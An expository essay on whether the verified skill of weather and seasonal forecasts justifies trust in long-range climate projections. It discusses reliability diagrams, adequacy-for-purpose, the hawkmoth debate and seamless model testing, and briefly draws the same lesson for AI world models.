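# Trusting Climate Projections on the Strength of Weather Forecasts, and What Carries Over to AI World Models

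## Checkable forecasts and uncheckable projections

Weather forecasts and climate projections come from the same kind of computer model. The model represents the atmosphere, and usually the ocean, sea ice and land surface, and uses the laws of physics to calculate how they change over time. A weather forecast gives the state of the atmosphere at a particular hour in the coming days. A climate projection gives the statistics of the weather decades or centuries ahead, such as a region's average summer temperature in the 2090s, assuming that greenhouse gases and other influences follow a specified path. Governments use these projections to plan emission cuts and sea walls, so they have to decide how far to trust them long before the 2090s.

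It is fairly easy to decide how far to trust weather forecasts, because anyone can compare them with the weather that follows. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre, runs its main model from midnight and noon every day. Checking each run at ten daily lead times gives 7,300 comparisons a year for a single variable. Before ECMWF upgraded the model in November 2024, its staff compared the new version with the old one on more than 1,000 forecast runs, according to *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025). Centres also exchange scores under common standards, and ECMWF has the best overall results for winds and temperatures higher in the atmosphere. In their separate comparisons of rainfall and temperature near the ground, ECMWF staff concede that other centres have partly taken the lead at short range. Staff can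 also find mistakes quickly. Soon after the upgrade they noticed that some runs had become rather extreme, and they expect to correct this in a later version.

A climate projection for 2100 issued in 2026 cannot be scored for 74 years. There will then be only one outcome to score it against, compared with thousands for weather forecasts, and the decisions it informed will be decades old.

### How one model does both jobs

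Modellers divide the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of cells and store the temperature, wind, humidity and so on for each cell. Call this whole list of numbers x. The equations of motion, together with the conservation of mass, energy and water, give the rate at which every number in the list changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x, f, \theta)$$

Here f is the forcing, a change (in watts per square metre) imposed on the planet's energy budget, for example by added carbon dioxide. The symbol θ stands for model settings whose values nobody knows exactly. The computer evaluates F, moves x forward by a few minutes, and repeats.

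The cells in ECMWF's medium-range forecasts are about 9 km across. Climate models have to simulate centuries, and finer grids take much more computation, so they mostly use cells nearer 100 km. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist whose work in the 1960s established why weather forecasts lose their accuracy, estimated in *Climatic Predictability* (1975) that halving a model's resolution might make it run ten times as fast.

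A thundercloud a few kilometres wide is too small for a model with 100 km grid cells to represent, but it still moves heat and water and reflects sunlight. Modellers therefore add a parametrization, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of such small processes from the quantities the model does represent. Lorenz warned that a formula that fits the data well can be inaccurate outside their range. For example, some models of his day calculated albedo, the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, from the average temperature at each latitude. All standard weather observations come from a warm interval between ice ages, so a relation fitted to them might not hold in an ice age.

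Parametrizations contain numbers that measurements constrain only loosely, such as the rate at which a cloud mixes with the drier air around it. Modellers tune these numbers until the model's output matches chosen observations, which makes those observations less useful for testing the model. Weather centres also tune their treatment of uncertainty. For its 2024 upgrade, ECMWF made a 15% cut to one set of the small disturbances it adds to its starting states.

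Weather and climate groups also share components. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling) describes a new ocean and sea-ice component for ECMWF's forecasting system, planned for early 2026. The component comes from a framework already used in climate science.

### What depends on the starting state and what depends on the forcing

The forcing hardly changes over a week, so a forecast depends on the starting value of x. Observations never determine that value exactly. When researchers ran models from almost identical starting states, small errors generally doubled every two to four days. Better instruments can reduce the error only so far, because errors in motions too small for the grid grow to full size within a fraction of a day and spread to larger motions. Lorenz estimated that after about a day they cause temperature errors of about one degree in the large-scale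 pattern. If errors double every three days, one degree on day 1 becomes eight by day 10, although growth slows as the forecast nears the accuracy of a random guess. He put the absolute limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks.

Climate scientists can still say something about 2100 because their projections are about statistics. The usual averaging period for climate is 30 years, according to the *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later, but the *Glossary* notes that changes in the statistics may still be predictable when outside conditions change. Aircraft design relies on something similar. Engineers cannot predict each eddy around a wing, but the average lift follows quite dependably from the wing's shape and speed.

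Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first kind predicts how the climate will change over time, such as whether next winter or the next century will be colder than this one. It works only as long as the present state, especially a slowly changing part such as sea surface temperature, still influences what comes later. The second kind predicts how the climate's statistics would differ under different conditions, regardless of chronological order. Lorenz's example was a doubling of carbon dioxide. People now use the terms more broadly, with predictability of the first kind covering any case where the starting state sets the limit, including daily weather, and predictability of the second kind covering any case where the outcome depends on forcing or other outside conditions.

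A projection for 2100 belongs mostly to the second kind, but people want to know how the coming century will actually unfold. Lorenz recognized this, and wrote that for lack of skill they might have to settle for the effect of the carbon dioxide alone. The change that a forcing such as carbon dioxide causes is called the forced response. It leaves out internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate system produces by itself. The best-known example is El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific.

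Modellers separate the forced response from internal variability by using an ensemble, a set of runs that differ in starting state, settings or model. Suppose they run one model 50 times under the same forcing, from slightly different starting states. El Niños occur in different years in each run, so averaging all 50 mostly cancels them and leaves the forced response. The spread among the runs shows how far internal variability could push the real climate away from that response. One run of a few decades would not be enough. Lorenz's reason was that if today's ocean makes the next few decades predictable, that predictability makes them untypical of the long-run climate. To find the effect of carbon dioxide, modellers need runs that outlast the influence of the starting state.

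Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, treats both weather and climate prediction as calculating probability distributions, because the data, the equations and the outside influences are all uncertain. Ensembles are the practical way to do this, but varying the settings and the models captures only part of the uncertainty about F itself. *Predictability and Chaos* (2003) uses the term "model inadequacy" for imperfections of a single model or a whole class of models. If every ensemble member shares a mistake, it does not show up in the spread between them.

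### Scenarios, sensitivity and CMIP

The assumed path of forcing in a projection comes from a scenario, a plausible and internally consistent account of how emissions and land use might develop. A projection therefore describes how the climate would respond if emissions followed that path, and any probability it gives applies only to the response. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, decline to give probabilities for the scenarios themselves because the necessary judgments are subjective and not widely shared. They require only that each scenario be plausible, and judgments of plausibility change. The highest emissions in the previous set of scenarios are now considered implausible because renewable energy became cheaper, governments adopted climate policies and emissions followed a lower path.

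The new high scenario has lower emissions than the previous one, but the climate's response is still uncertain. Warming under the new scenario could still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from IAMC, a consortium of groups that model energy, land use and the economy. The choice of scenario matters less up to about 2050, because the scenarios diverge little before then. In *Verification of regional model trends*, van Oldenborgh, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues argue that scientists could work towards real climate forecasts for that period, with probabilities that anyone can test.

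Most of the projections that governments see come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments with the same inputs so that differences in the results come from the models. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30 centres expect to contribute to CMIP7, the current round, which follows CMIP5 and CMIP6. CMIP7's seven scenarios range from the highest emissions its designers find plausible to cuts that hold warming close to 1.5°C.

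Two standard quantities summarise how strongly a model, or the real planet, responds to carbon dioxide. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, after the oceans have had time to adjust. Transient climate response (TCR) is the warming when carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, reaches double its starting level, which takes about 70 years. TCR is smaller than ECS because the oceans are still absorbing heat at that point. The IPCC's best estimate of ECS in its sixth assessment was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. No one can measure ECS directly, because that would mean doubling carbon dioxide, holding everything else fixed and waiting for centuries.

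### Checking probabilities with a reliability diagram

Whether it rains on a given day doesn't make a forecast of a 60% chance of rain right or wrong, so such forecasts have to be judged in large numbers. They are reliable if it rains on 60% of the days that get a 60% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. To check this, a forecaster groups past forecasts by stated probability, counts how often it rained in each group, and plots the observed frequency against the stated probability in a reliability diagram. The example below uses invented numbers for 600 rain forecasts.

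| Stated probability of rain | Number of forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| 30% | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| 70% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 90% | 100 | 81 | 81% |

Perfectly reliable forecasts would lie on the diagonal, where the first column equals the last. These forecasts cross the diagonal at 50% and have a shallower slope, because rain came more often than forecast after low probabilities and less often than forecast after high ones. Forecasters call this pattern overconfidence. Van Oldenborgh and his co-authors note that it is common enough in seasonal forecasting that centres often combine several models to get reliable probabilities.

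Some of the gap could be luck, but luck alone is a poor explanation for the 90% group's result. If those forecasts were reliable and the days independent, the number of rainy days in 100 would typically vary by about 3 around 90. The count was 81, a shortfall of three times that amount. The 64 rainy days in the 70% group are much weaker evidence of overconfidence, since the typical variation there is between 4 and 5. With ten forecasts per group instead of a hundred, the table would barely help distinguish an overconfident forecaster from an unlucky one.

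Reliability alone does not make forecasts useful. It rained on 44% of the 600 days, so a forecaster who said "44%" every morning would have landed exactly on the diagonal. Ferranti (2012), in *Calibration and validation of seasonal forecasts*, therefore also looks for sharpness, meaning probabilities that spread out towards 0% and 100%.

ECMWF applies the same idea to the spread of its ensembles. Its staff sort forecasts into groups by spread and check whether the groups with more spread also had larger errors. The match is generally good six days ahead but only moderate one day ahead.

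All of this needs many cases, and averaging over long periods leaves few. The historical simulations in CMIP7 run from 1850 to the end of 2021, which is long enough for only five complete 30-year periods, with a warming trend across them. Five are too few to fill a reliability diagram for 30-year climates, let alone for climates with twice the carbon dioxide.

### Record, bridging premise, conclusion

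Anyone who wants to trust a projection for 2100 because of how a model has performed elsewhere has to argue in three steps. With seasonal forecasts as the evidence, the steps might run:

1. Record: when the model gave an 80% chance of a warm season, a warm season followed about 80% of the time.
2. Bridging premise: whatever made those probabilities reliable also governs the response to a doubling of carbon dioxide.
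3. Conclusion: the model's probabilities for the climate of 2100 deserve similar trust.

The bridging premise is the assumption that must hold for success on checkable predictions to count in favour of uncheckable ones. It changes with the source of the track record, which could also be, for example, the past century or an ancient climate.

Even tomorrow's forecast needs such a premise, since nobody has checked it yet, but the premise is modest. Forecasters run the current version of their model over past periods whose outcome they know (these runs are called hindcasts, or re-forecasts at ECMWF). They then assume only that tomorrow's weather will resemble the weather of those periods. Trusting a projection for 2100 requires assuming that the model will stay accurate as the climate itself changes. Lorenz's albedo formula shows how that assumption can fail, because the formula has an excellent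 record in the present climate but may not hold in a different one.

A good record can also come from errors that cancel. Ferranti describes a version of ECMWF's seasonal system in which summer sea-surface temperatures in the equatorial Pacific varied too much, with 1.3 times the observed variance. The simulated atmosphere responded too weakly to each degree of warming or cooling, and the two errors largely offset each other in the effects on distant regions. Someone who scored only those distant effects would have overrated the model. There is no particular reason to expect the errors to keep cancelling if carbon dioxide doubles.

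An AI world model, as the term is used here, is an AI system that represents how the world works and gives probabilities for claims about it without pursuing goals of its own. People who want to rely on one face the same problem. They can score its answers to questions that resolve within weeks or months, but they may most want its help with questions whose answers will come too late to act on, such as whether a new technology will do serious harm once it is widely used. A good score on the short-term questions supports trust in its long-term answers only with a bridging premise that accuracy on the first carries over to the second.

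## Stating what the model must be good enough for

Nobody can judge a bridging premise until its conclusion is specific. "The model's projections for 2100 deserve trust" covers both the average temperature of the planet and the hottest afternoon in one city, and a model could be good enough for the first and useless for the second. Someone judging a projection should therefore begin by writing down the variable, the region, the time horizon and the largest error they can tolerate. Here are two invented purposes, each of which also assumes a particular scenario:

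| | Global warming | Rain in one river basin |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Change in annual mean surface temperature | Change in total summer rainfall |
| Region | The whole planet | 50,000 km², about five grid cells of a typical climate model |
| Horizon | 2081–2100 compared with 1995–2014 | 2081–2100 compared with 1995–2014 |
| Tolerated error | 1°C | 10% of present rainfall |
| Decision | How fast to cut emissions | How large a reservoir to build |

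If researchers leave these choices open, it is hard to tell whether their results disagree. *Comparing Methods to Constrain Future European Climate Projections Using a Consistent Framework* reports that groups narrowing down climate projections had worked on different variables, periods, regions and sets of models. To compare eight of their methods, the study had to settle on the change in summer temperature and rainfall in three parts of Europe between 1995–2014 and 2041–60.

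How much error is tolerable depends on the decision the model is meant to inform. *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* criticizes detailed climate probabilities for the United Kingdom, but it accepts that knowing roughly what lies ahead may well be reason enough to cut emissions.

### Why a good fit does not verify a model

In the early 1990s, American agencies used computer models to assess whether radioactive waste would stay put under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Modellers often reported that they had "verified" or "validated" such models. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system.

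Part of their argument is logical. Suppose a writer says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise her paper. Finding her at home doesn't prove that it is raining, because she may have stayed in for another reason. Similarly, observations that match a model's predictions don't prove the model is right, because a different model could predict them too. Failed predictions are also hard to interpret. If it rains and the writer is out because of a death in the family, her statement was incomplete rather than false. Natural systems are "open" in this sense, since modellers never have all the inputs and cannot list every circumstance that matters.

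Oreskes and colleagues call it underdetermination when the available data fit more than one model. As a simplified example, suppose the planet has warmed by 1°C. Model A warms by 0.5°C for each watt per square metre (W/m²) of forcing, and its estimate of past forcing is 2 W/m². Model B warms by 0.8°C per W/m², but its estimate is 1.25 W/m² because pollution particles reflect more sunlight in that model. Both models reproduce the 1°C of warming. If forcing later reaches 5 W/m², however, model A projects 2.5°C of warming and model B projects 4°C.

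Tuning makes this harder to spot. Some hydrologists adjust a model to one half of their data and then check it against the other half. The model usually fits the second half poorly, so they adjust it again, and the second half is no longer a test. Oreskes and colleagues call the resulting fit "forced".

The logical argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, as they accept, so it gives no special reason to distrust climate models. They also accept that observations can support a model by degrees, and that numerous, varied observations support it more strongly. They expected the same limits to hold for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. Underdetermination is the more serious problem for projections, because models that fit the past equally well may disagree about what a planner needs to know.

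### Testing a claim about the model's use

Climate scientists know before testing their model that it is false as a complete description of the climate, because they built it with simplified clouds and 100 km cells, so it is odd to ask whether observations confirm it. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd had argued that observations do confirm climate models. Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, answered that a good fit with observations may instead confirm the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose.

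Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, distinguishes two meanings of "adequate". A model is adequate in a single instance if using it that time achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. A model that correctly projects the warming in 2100 by luck is adequate only in the first sense. A government deciding today can't know whether a projection will turn out right by luck, so it needs reasons to think that the model is adequate in the second sense.

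Adequacy also depends on who uses the model, how and in what circumstances. Parker discusses a computer model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, which researchers built to screen and rank water policies up to the end of the century. It had to represent floods and droughts well enough and run fast, because the planners wanted to test many policies within a five-year programme. A more realistic model that took months per run would have been worse for this job.

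The most straightforward evidence that a model is adequate comes from direct tests, in which people use it for its purpose many times and count the successes. Weather forecasters can do this, but climate scientists cannot, because they run models under several scenarios and at most one of those will happen. They have to rely on indirect tests, where the model does a related job, and on what they know about how it was built. For example, someone who wants to know how ocean currents will respond to warming can rule out a model that contains no currents without testing it.

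An indirect test supports using a model for a purpose only to the extent that the test resembles that purpose. In Parker's example, scientists want to simulate how radioactive material would spread from a local reactor, and they test their model on other materials in other places. If the test sites are flat and the reactor is among hills, success gives only weak support. For the Rhine model, the researchers checked whether it put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds where damage begins, and whether altering dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. The model passed, and they called it fit for purpose, but Parker points out that they did not explain why passing those checks was enough.

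It is not always obvious what a good model should get right, either. Errors can cancel, as they did in the ECMWF seasonal system that Ferranti described, so correcting a model's winds might make its rainfall less accurate. An evaluator who finds large errors in the winds has to work out whether they offset other errors before deciding what they mean.

### Global temperature and one basin's summer rain

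*Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections* (Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn, 2017) points out that climate models are usually evaluated by how closely their results fit observations. It considers three kinds of reason for inferring that a model is adequate for long-term projections: its empirical accuracy, the robustness of its results, and support from background knowledge. Each can strengthen the case for adequacy, but even all three together do not guarantee it. Parker objects that the paper says little about how to combine them. For the two purposes in the table, though, all three favour the global projection.

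Empirical accuracy is easier to establish for global temperature because there is less noise. Global mean temperature typically fluctuates by about 0.1°C from year to year, and averaging over 20 years removes most of that. Suppose the basin gets 200 mm of rain in an average summer, with a standard deviation of 50 mm between years. If the years are independent, the difference between two 20-year averages has a standard deviation of 50 × √(2/20), or about 16 mm. Even a model with a perfect forced response would then miss the actual change by more than the tolerated 20 mm about one time in five, because of internal variability alone. The same noise makes it harder to check the model against the basin's past rainfall. Models have also missed some regional trends that were large enough to detect despite the noise.

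A result is robust if it holds up across different models. All the main climate models project warming when carbon dioxide rises, but for many river basins they disagree about whether summer rain will increase or decrease. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share their mistakes, but models that disagree about the sign of a change are clearly a poor basis for estimating it to within 10%.

Background knowledge separates the two purposes further. Energy conservation ties global warming to a few quantities:

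$$N = F - \lambda\,\Delta T$$

Here F is the forcing, ΔT is the warming, λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, and N is the heat still going into the planet, mainly the oceans. The heat that winds and currents move between regions cancels out in the global total, though winds and currents can still affect λ. Doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 3.9 W/m². N is zero once the oceans have adjusted, so if λ is 1.3 W/m² per degree, the warming is 3°C, the IPCC's best estimate of ECS.

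Physics also partly constrains rainfall, since air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree of warming. But the rain that falls on one basin depends on whether winds still bring that air there, how dry the soil is, and thunderstorms too small for the grid. These effects don't cancel out over an area of five grid cells.

So the case for the global projection is fairly good with a tolerance of 1°C, and the case for the basin projection is poor with a tolerance of 10%. A stricter tolerance would weaken the first case, because the IPCC's likely range for ECS is far too wide for anyone who needs to know global warming to within 0.2°C. Scientists already treat the same model differently for different purposes. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how some gave certain CMIP6 models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other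 variables.

### The hawkmoth argument

All of this assumes that a slightly wrong model can still be useful. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) challenges that assumption for nonlinear models, in which effects are not proportional to causes. Every model of the atmosphere is nonlinear. A model has structural error when its equations have the wrong form, so that no choice of settings would make them right. The paper argues that even the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's ability to give probabilities that people can base decisions on.

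They illustrate this with fish in a pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond could hold. A forecaster believes that the fraction changes each week according to

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

but the true rule is

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,4r_t(1-r_t) + \varepsilon\,\tfrac{16}{5}\,r_t\,(1-2r_t^2+r_t^3)$$

with ε = 0.1. If both rules start from the same r, their values one week later never differ by more than 0.005. The worst case is r = 0.85344, for which the forecaster's rule gives 0.50031 and the true rule gives 0.49531.

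The forecaster doesn't know today's r exactly, so he uses an ensemble of 1,024 starting values consistent with what he knows. Frigg and colleagues ran the same ensemble through both rules, divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 bins and counted the members in each bin. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they did not overlap at all, so the forecaster was nearly certain of things that would not happen.

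The timing follows roughly from how fast errors grow. The forecaster's rule doubles small differences each week on average, so an error of 0.005 after one week becomes 0.04 after four weeks, slightly more than the width of a bin, and 0.64 after eight, which is most of the possible range. The ensemble's starting values were so close together that it had not yet spread out enough to cover the error.

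Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation for 2,048 randomly chosen starting ensembles and often found the same problem. At eight weeks, the forecaster's probabilities were in line with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, the mismatch was about as bad as in the first example.

Errors too small to notice on a graph can also be costly. In another simulation, the forecaster opened a casino and set the odds from his four-week probabilities, which had looked fine. Nine gamblers who knew no more than he did each bet 10% of their money per round on outcomes whose probability fell within a fixed range. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least ten times the money they started with. The casino survived only when the forecaster shortened his odds, treating every outcome as at least 20% likely.

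Thompson and Smith's *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* calls sensitivity to a model's mathematical structure the "hawkmoth effect". It is worse than the butterfly effect, the corresponding sensitivity to starting conditions that Lorenz studied, because an ensemble of starting states can deal with the butterfly effect if the equations are right, but not with a wrong equation that every member shares.

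Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to extend the argument beyond fish. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its trajectories only slightly. Mathematicians have proved this property only under strict conditions, and no one has shown that complex models meet them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that people who use a nonlinear model for prediction should have to argue that it is structurally stable. They acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that probabilities diverge whenever a model lacks this stability.

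### Which claims survive the replies

One reply is that when Frigg and colleagues ran the fish simulation for longer, the two sets of probabilities looked similar again at 16 and 32 weeks. By then the starting values hardly mattered, and each ensemble had settled into its rule's long-run pattern, which is the pond's equivalent of a climate. Projections for 2100 are mostly about long-run statistics like these.

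They respond, correctly, that similar equations can have different long-run patterns. If we change the 4 in the forecaster's rule to 3.83, the population ends up repeating a cycle of three values. They add that the real climate, unlike the pond, has no fixed long-run pattern. So climate scientists can't assume that a nearly correct model has nearly correct statistics, but the divergence at eight weeks doesn't show that the statistics are wrong.

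Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, take the argument's presumed targets to be at least some climate science projects. How many projects the argument threatens depends on what those projects predict. Frigg and colleagues single out UKCP09, a set of British projections issued in 2009 that gave probabilities for quantities such as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They accept that broader features of a system's behaviour can be easier to predict.

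Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, dispute the mathematics. In the strong form of the butterfly effect, almost all nearby starting states drift apart exponentially fast. A lack of structural stability is a much weaker condition. It requires only that some nearby equations behave differently, however few they are and however long the difference takes to appear. Showing that "almost all" nearby models go wrong would require a natural way to measure the share of possible equations that do, and Nabergall and colleagues point out that none exists. Frigg and colleagues rely on the lack of such a measure when they reject averaging over all possible models, so it is also a difficulty for their claim that the problem is the normal case.

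Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural errors sometimes dominate. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy, ECMWF's ensemble predicted that the storm would come ashore at New York, while an American centre's ensemble predicted that it would go out to sea. But modellers find that small changes, such as retuning a setting, usually leave a model's climate much the same. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that scientists have to look at the evidence case by case.

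*An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) rejects these criticisms. It restates the problem as a limit on models whose dynamics are structurally unstable, a narrower claim than one about any nonlinear model with the slightest error.

A small structural error can make a model's detailed probabilities badly wrong, and an ensemble from that model alone may not reveal the error. The evidence does not support the claim that this happens to nearly all nonlinear models, or that it makes broad averages such as global warming unpredictable. The disagreement about who bears the burden of proof matters less for someone judging a projection, because they need positive evidence that the model is adequate for their purpose either way. That evidence can come from tests and physical understanding, and need not include a proof of structural stability.

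### Extrapolating to a climate nobody has observed

It is difficult to assess the evidence case by case when the case has never occurred. Nobody has directly measured temperatures at twice the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, so a projection for that level extrapolates beyond all the direct measurements used to build and tune the model.

Hydrologists sometimes return to a groundwater model years later and compare its predictions with what happened. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such checks, in which none of the models had predicted accurately. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, and others had not foreseen changes in the conditions driving it. In several cases, the modellers had fitted the model to a short record that did not cover the range of conditions that could occur. Five groundwater models are weak evidence of how often climate models will fail, but climate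 modellers also have to tune on a short record from a narrow range of conditions.

It therefore helps to ask which parts of the model produce the answer, and whether those parts would still work in the new climate. Energy conservation will hold at any carbon dioxide level, but a cloud formula tuned to today's clouds may not. Global warming depends on both, since clouds affect λ, and that is a major reason the ECS range is still wide. The basin's rainfall depends on clouds as well as local winds, soils and storms, so more of that answer comes from formulas that might fail.

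A planner who cannot show that a model is adequate for one purpose can try a less demanding purpose. The philosopher Joel Katzav proposed judging climate models by whether their results are real possibilities, meaning outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker treats finding such possibilities as one such purpose. The planner with the reservoir could treat each model's projected rainfall change as a possibility and check whether the design copes with all of them, rather than needing the change to within 10%. The design could still fail if rainfall changed in a way that none of the models projected.

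## Testing a climate model on weather and seasonal forecasts

A thunderstorm lasts only hours, but the formulas that produce it in tomorrow's forecast can also produce the storms in a projection for 2100, so scientists can check those formulas against the weather. This reasoning underlies seamless prediction, the view that weather and climate share processes, so one model can be built for and tested on both timescales.

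Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008) argued in *Toward seamless prediction* for using seasonal forecasts to test climate models. Their co-author Rodwell recalls in *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction* that they pictured the path from emissions to climate change as a chain. It starts with "fast physics" such as clouds and convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces showers and thunderstorms. Later links include the influence of one region's weather on another's and the responses of the ocean, the ice and living things. A model's response to emissions can be only as good as the weakest link. Forecasts of a few hours or days test the fast physics, and seasonal forecasts test some of the slower links, but neither can test how an ice sheet changes over centuries.

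### Running a climate model as a weather forecaster

Large errors in a long climate run are hard to trace to a particular parametrization. Phillips, Potter and colleagues (2004) give two reasons in *Evaluating Parameterizations in General Circulation Models*. The run's average climate reflects many errors that partly offset each other. The simulated winds and humidity have also drifted from reality, so each parametrization receives unrealistic inputs and may give the wrong output even if its formula is right.

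They avoid both problems by starting the climate model from observed weather:

1. They take a weather centre's analysis, which is its best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at a given moment, and transfer it to the climate model's coarser grid.
2. They run a five-day forecast, and start another one from a new analysis each day.
3. They average the forecasts at each lead time and subtract what actually happened. Random errors mostly cancel, which leaves the model's bias and shows how it grows.
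4. They change the parametrization they suspect, repeat the forecasts, and then check the new version in long climate runs.

For as long as the simulated weather stays close to the real weather, most of the bias has to come from the parametrizations.

They tested CAM2, a model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States. Its five-day forecasts for April 1997 scored 0.83 on a standard measure of how well the forecast pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere matches the real one, where 1 is perfect. ECMWF's forecasts had scored 0.78 at the time, and those of the main American centre 0.74. The comparison favours CAM2, because it started from a later and better analysis than the weather centres had in 1997. But CAM2 was accurate enough for the test, which only aimed to keep the simulated weather realistic for a few days.

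CAM2's humidity forecasts were much worse. At a measurement site on the southern Great Plains in June and July 1997, they quickly became too dry in the lower atmosphere and too moist higher up. The model's ten-year summer average showed the same pattern. CAM2 also produced rain nearly every day, while real rain came in bursts. Its rain was much better in April, when large-scale winds supply more of the moisture, so researchers suspected the convection formula. The formula triggered convection whenever the air had any energy available for it. Researchers replaced this trigger with one that depends on how fast large-scale winds build up that energy. Energy could then accumulate between storms, so rain fell less often and more heavily, and the humidity error shrank. When Phillips and colleagues published, researchers were still checking whether the new trigger also improved the model's long-run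 climate.

Some of CAM2's other climate errors showed up early. The rain belt over the tropical Pacific split in two within the five-day forecasts, and the split was more pronounced in monthly and long-run averages. But a cold bias near the top of the tropical weather layer developed gradually, presumably because slow processes control it, and five-day forecasts are of little use for finding errors like that.

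The method also needs good analyses. Similar attempts in the 1980s failed because the analyses depended too much on the weather centre's own model, particularly for moisture, so comparing a climate model with an analysis was partly comparing two models. Phillips and colleagues used analyses from two centres to see how much the choice of analysis mattered. They also used field measurements that the centres do not normally include. The IPCC's *Shorter-Term Predictions Using Climate Models* credits better analyses and finer climate-model grids for making the approach workable.

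*The transpose-AMIP II experiment and its application*, by Williams, Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues, describes an international experiment that ran alongside CMIP5. Modelling centres started their climate models from the same analyses and ran weather forecasts with them. Williams and colleagues used the results to look for the origin of errors that many climate models share in simulating clouds over the Southern Ocean.

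### The first six hours

Over five days, errors in different processes have time to interact. Rodwell and Palmer (2007) look only at the first six hours of a forecast in *Using NWP to assess climate models* (NWP is numerical weather prediction, or forecasting by computer model).

The method uses a routine that weather centres already follow. Every six hours, a centre takes its latest short forecast, corrects it with new observations, and starts the next forecast from the corrected state. With a perfect model and unbiased observations, the corrections would average zero. If a model tends to cool the air over the Amazon by 0.1°C in every six-hour forecast, the corrections will have to warm it by about 0.1°C each time.

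In symbols, let $T_i(0)$ be the temperature at the start of forecast $i$, and $T_i(n)$ the temperature after six hours, or $n$ time steps. The correction before forecast $i$ is $T_i(0)-T_{i-1}(n)$. Averaged over $m$ forecasts,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[T_i(0)-T_{i-1}(n)\right]\approx-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[T_i(n)-T_i(0)\right]$$

The two sides differ only by $[T_m(n)-T_0(n)]/m$, which becomes negligible after many forecasts. The average correction is therefore nearly equal and opposite to the model's average drift in its first six hours, which Rodwell and Palmer call the systematic initial tendency. They start forecasts at four times of day so that daytime warming and night-time cooling cancel out.

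They wanted to test some alarming results from climateprediction.net, a project that ran altered versions of a British climate model on thousands of home computers. The versions' ECS ranged from about 2 to 12°C, and the project's scientists did not think any version's errors in simulating the present-day climate were large enough to reject it. Rodwell recounts that every version with an ECS above 6°C had its entrainment rate, which controls how fast a rising column of cloud mixes with the air around it, cut to a fifth of the usual value.

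Rodwell and Palmer made similar changes to ECMWF's model and ran 124 forecasts with each version, mostly for January 2005. The score in the table combines the drifts in temperature, humidity and wind over the whole globe, and a lower score is better. One way to weight the versions is to divide 1 by each score and scale the results so they add up to 1.

| Version of the model | Average size of temperature drift (°C per day) | Score | Weight |
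|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.378 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| New cloud formula | 0.376 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Entrainment divided by 5 | 0.608 | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| Entrainment multiplied by 3 | 0.454 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

The low-entrainment version was clearly the worst. Its rising clouds lost too little moisture and buoyancy to their surroundings, so they heated the air too strongly. Rodwell and Palmer describe the setting as rejected, but under these weights it keeps about 70% of the standard version's weight. They admit that the choice of formula is somewhat arbitrary. Squaring the scores first would reduce the low-entrainment version's weight to about 0.15, so the ranking is more convincing than any particular weight.

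### Why errors rarely cancel in the first hours

The low-entrainment version looked much better in longer tests. By day five its rainfall over the Amazon was 6.1 mm a day, against 5.8 mm in the standard version and 7.1 mm in reality, although the uncertainty ranges of the two versions overlap. When Rodwell and Palmer ran a conventional test of its present-day climate, it passed despite its badly wrong convection. Its error was 1.39 times the standard version's, but some versions that climateprediction.net had accepted had larger errors.

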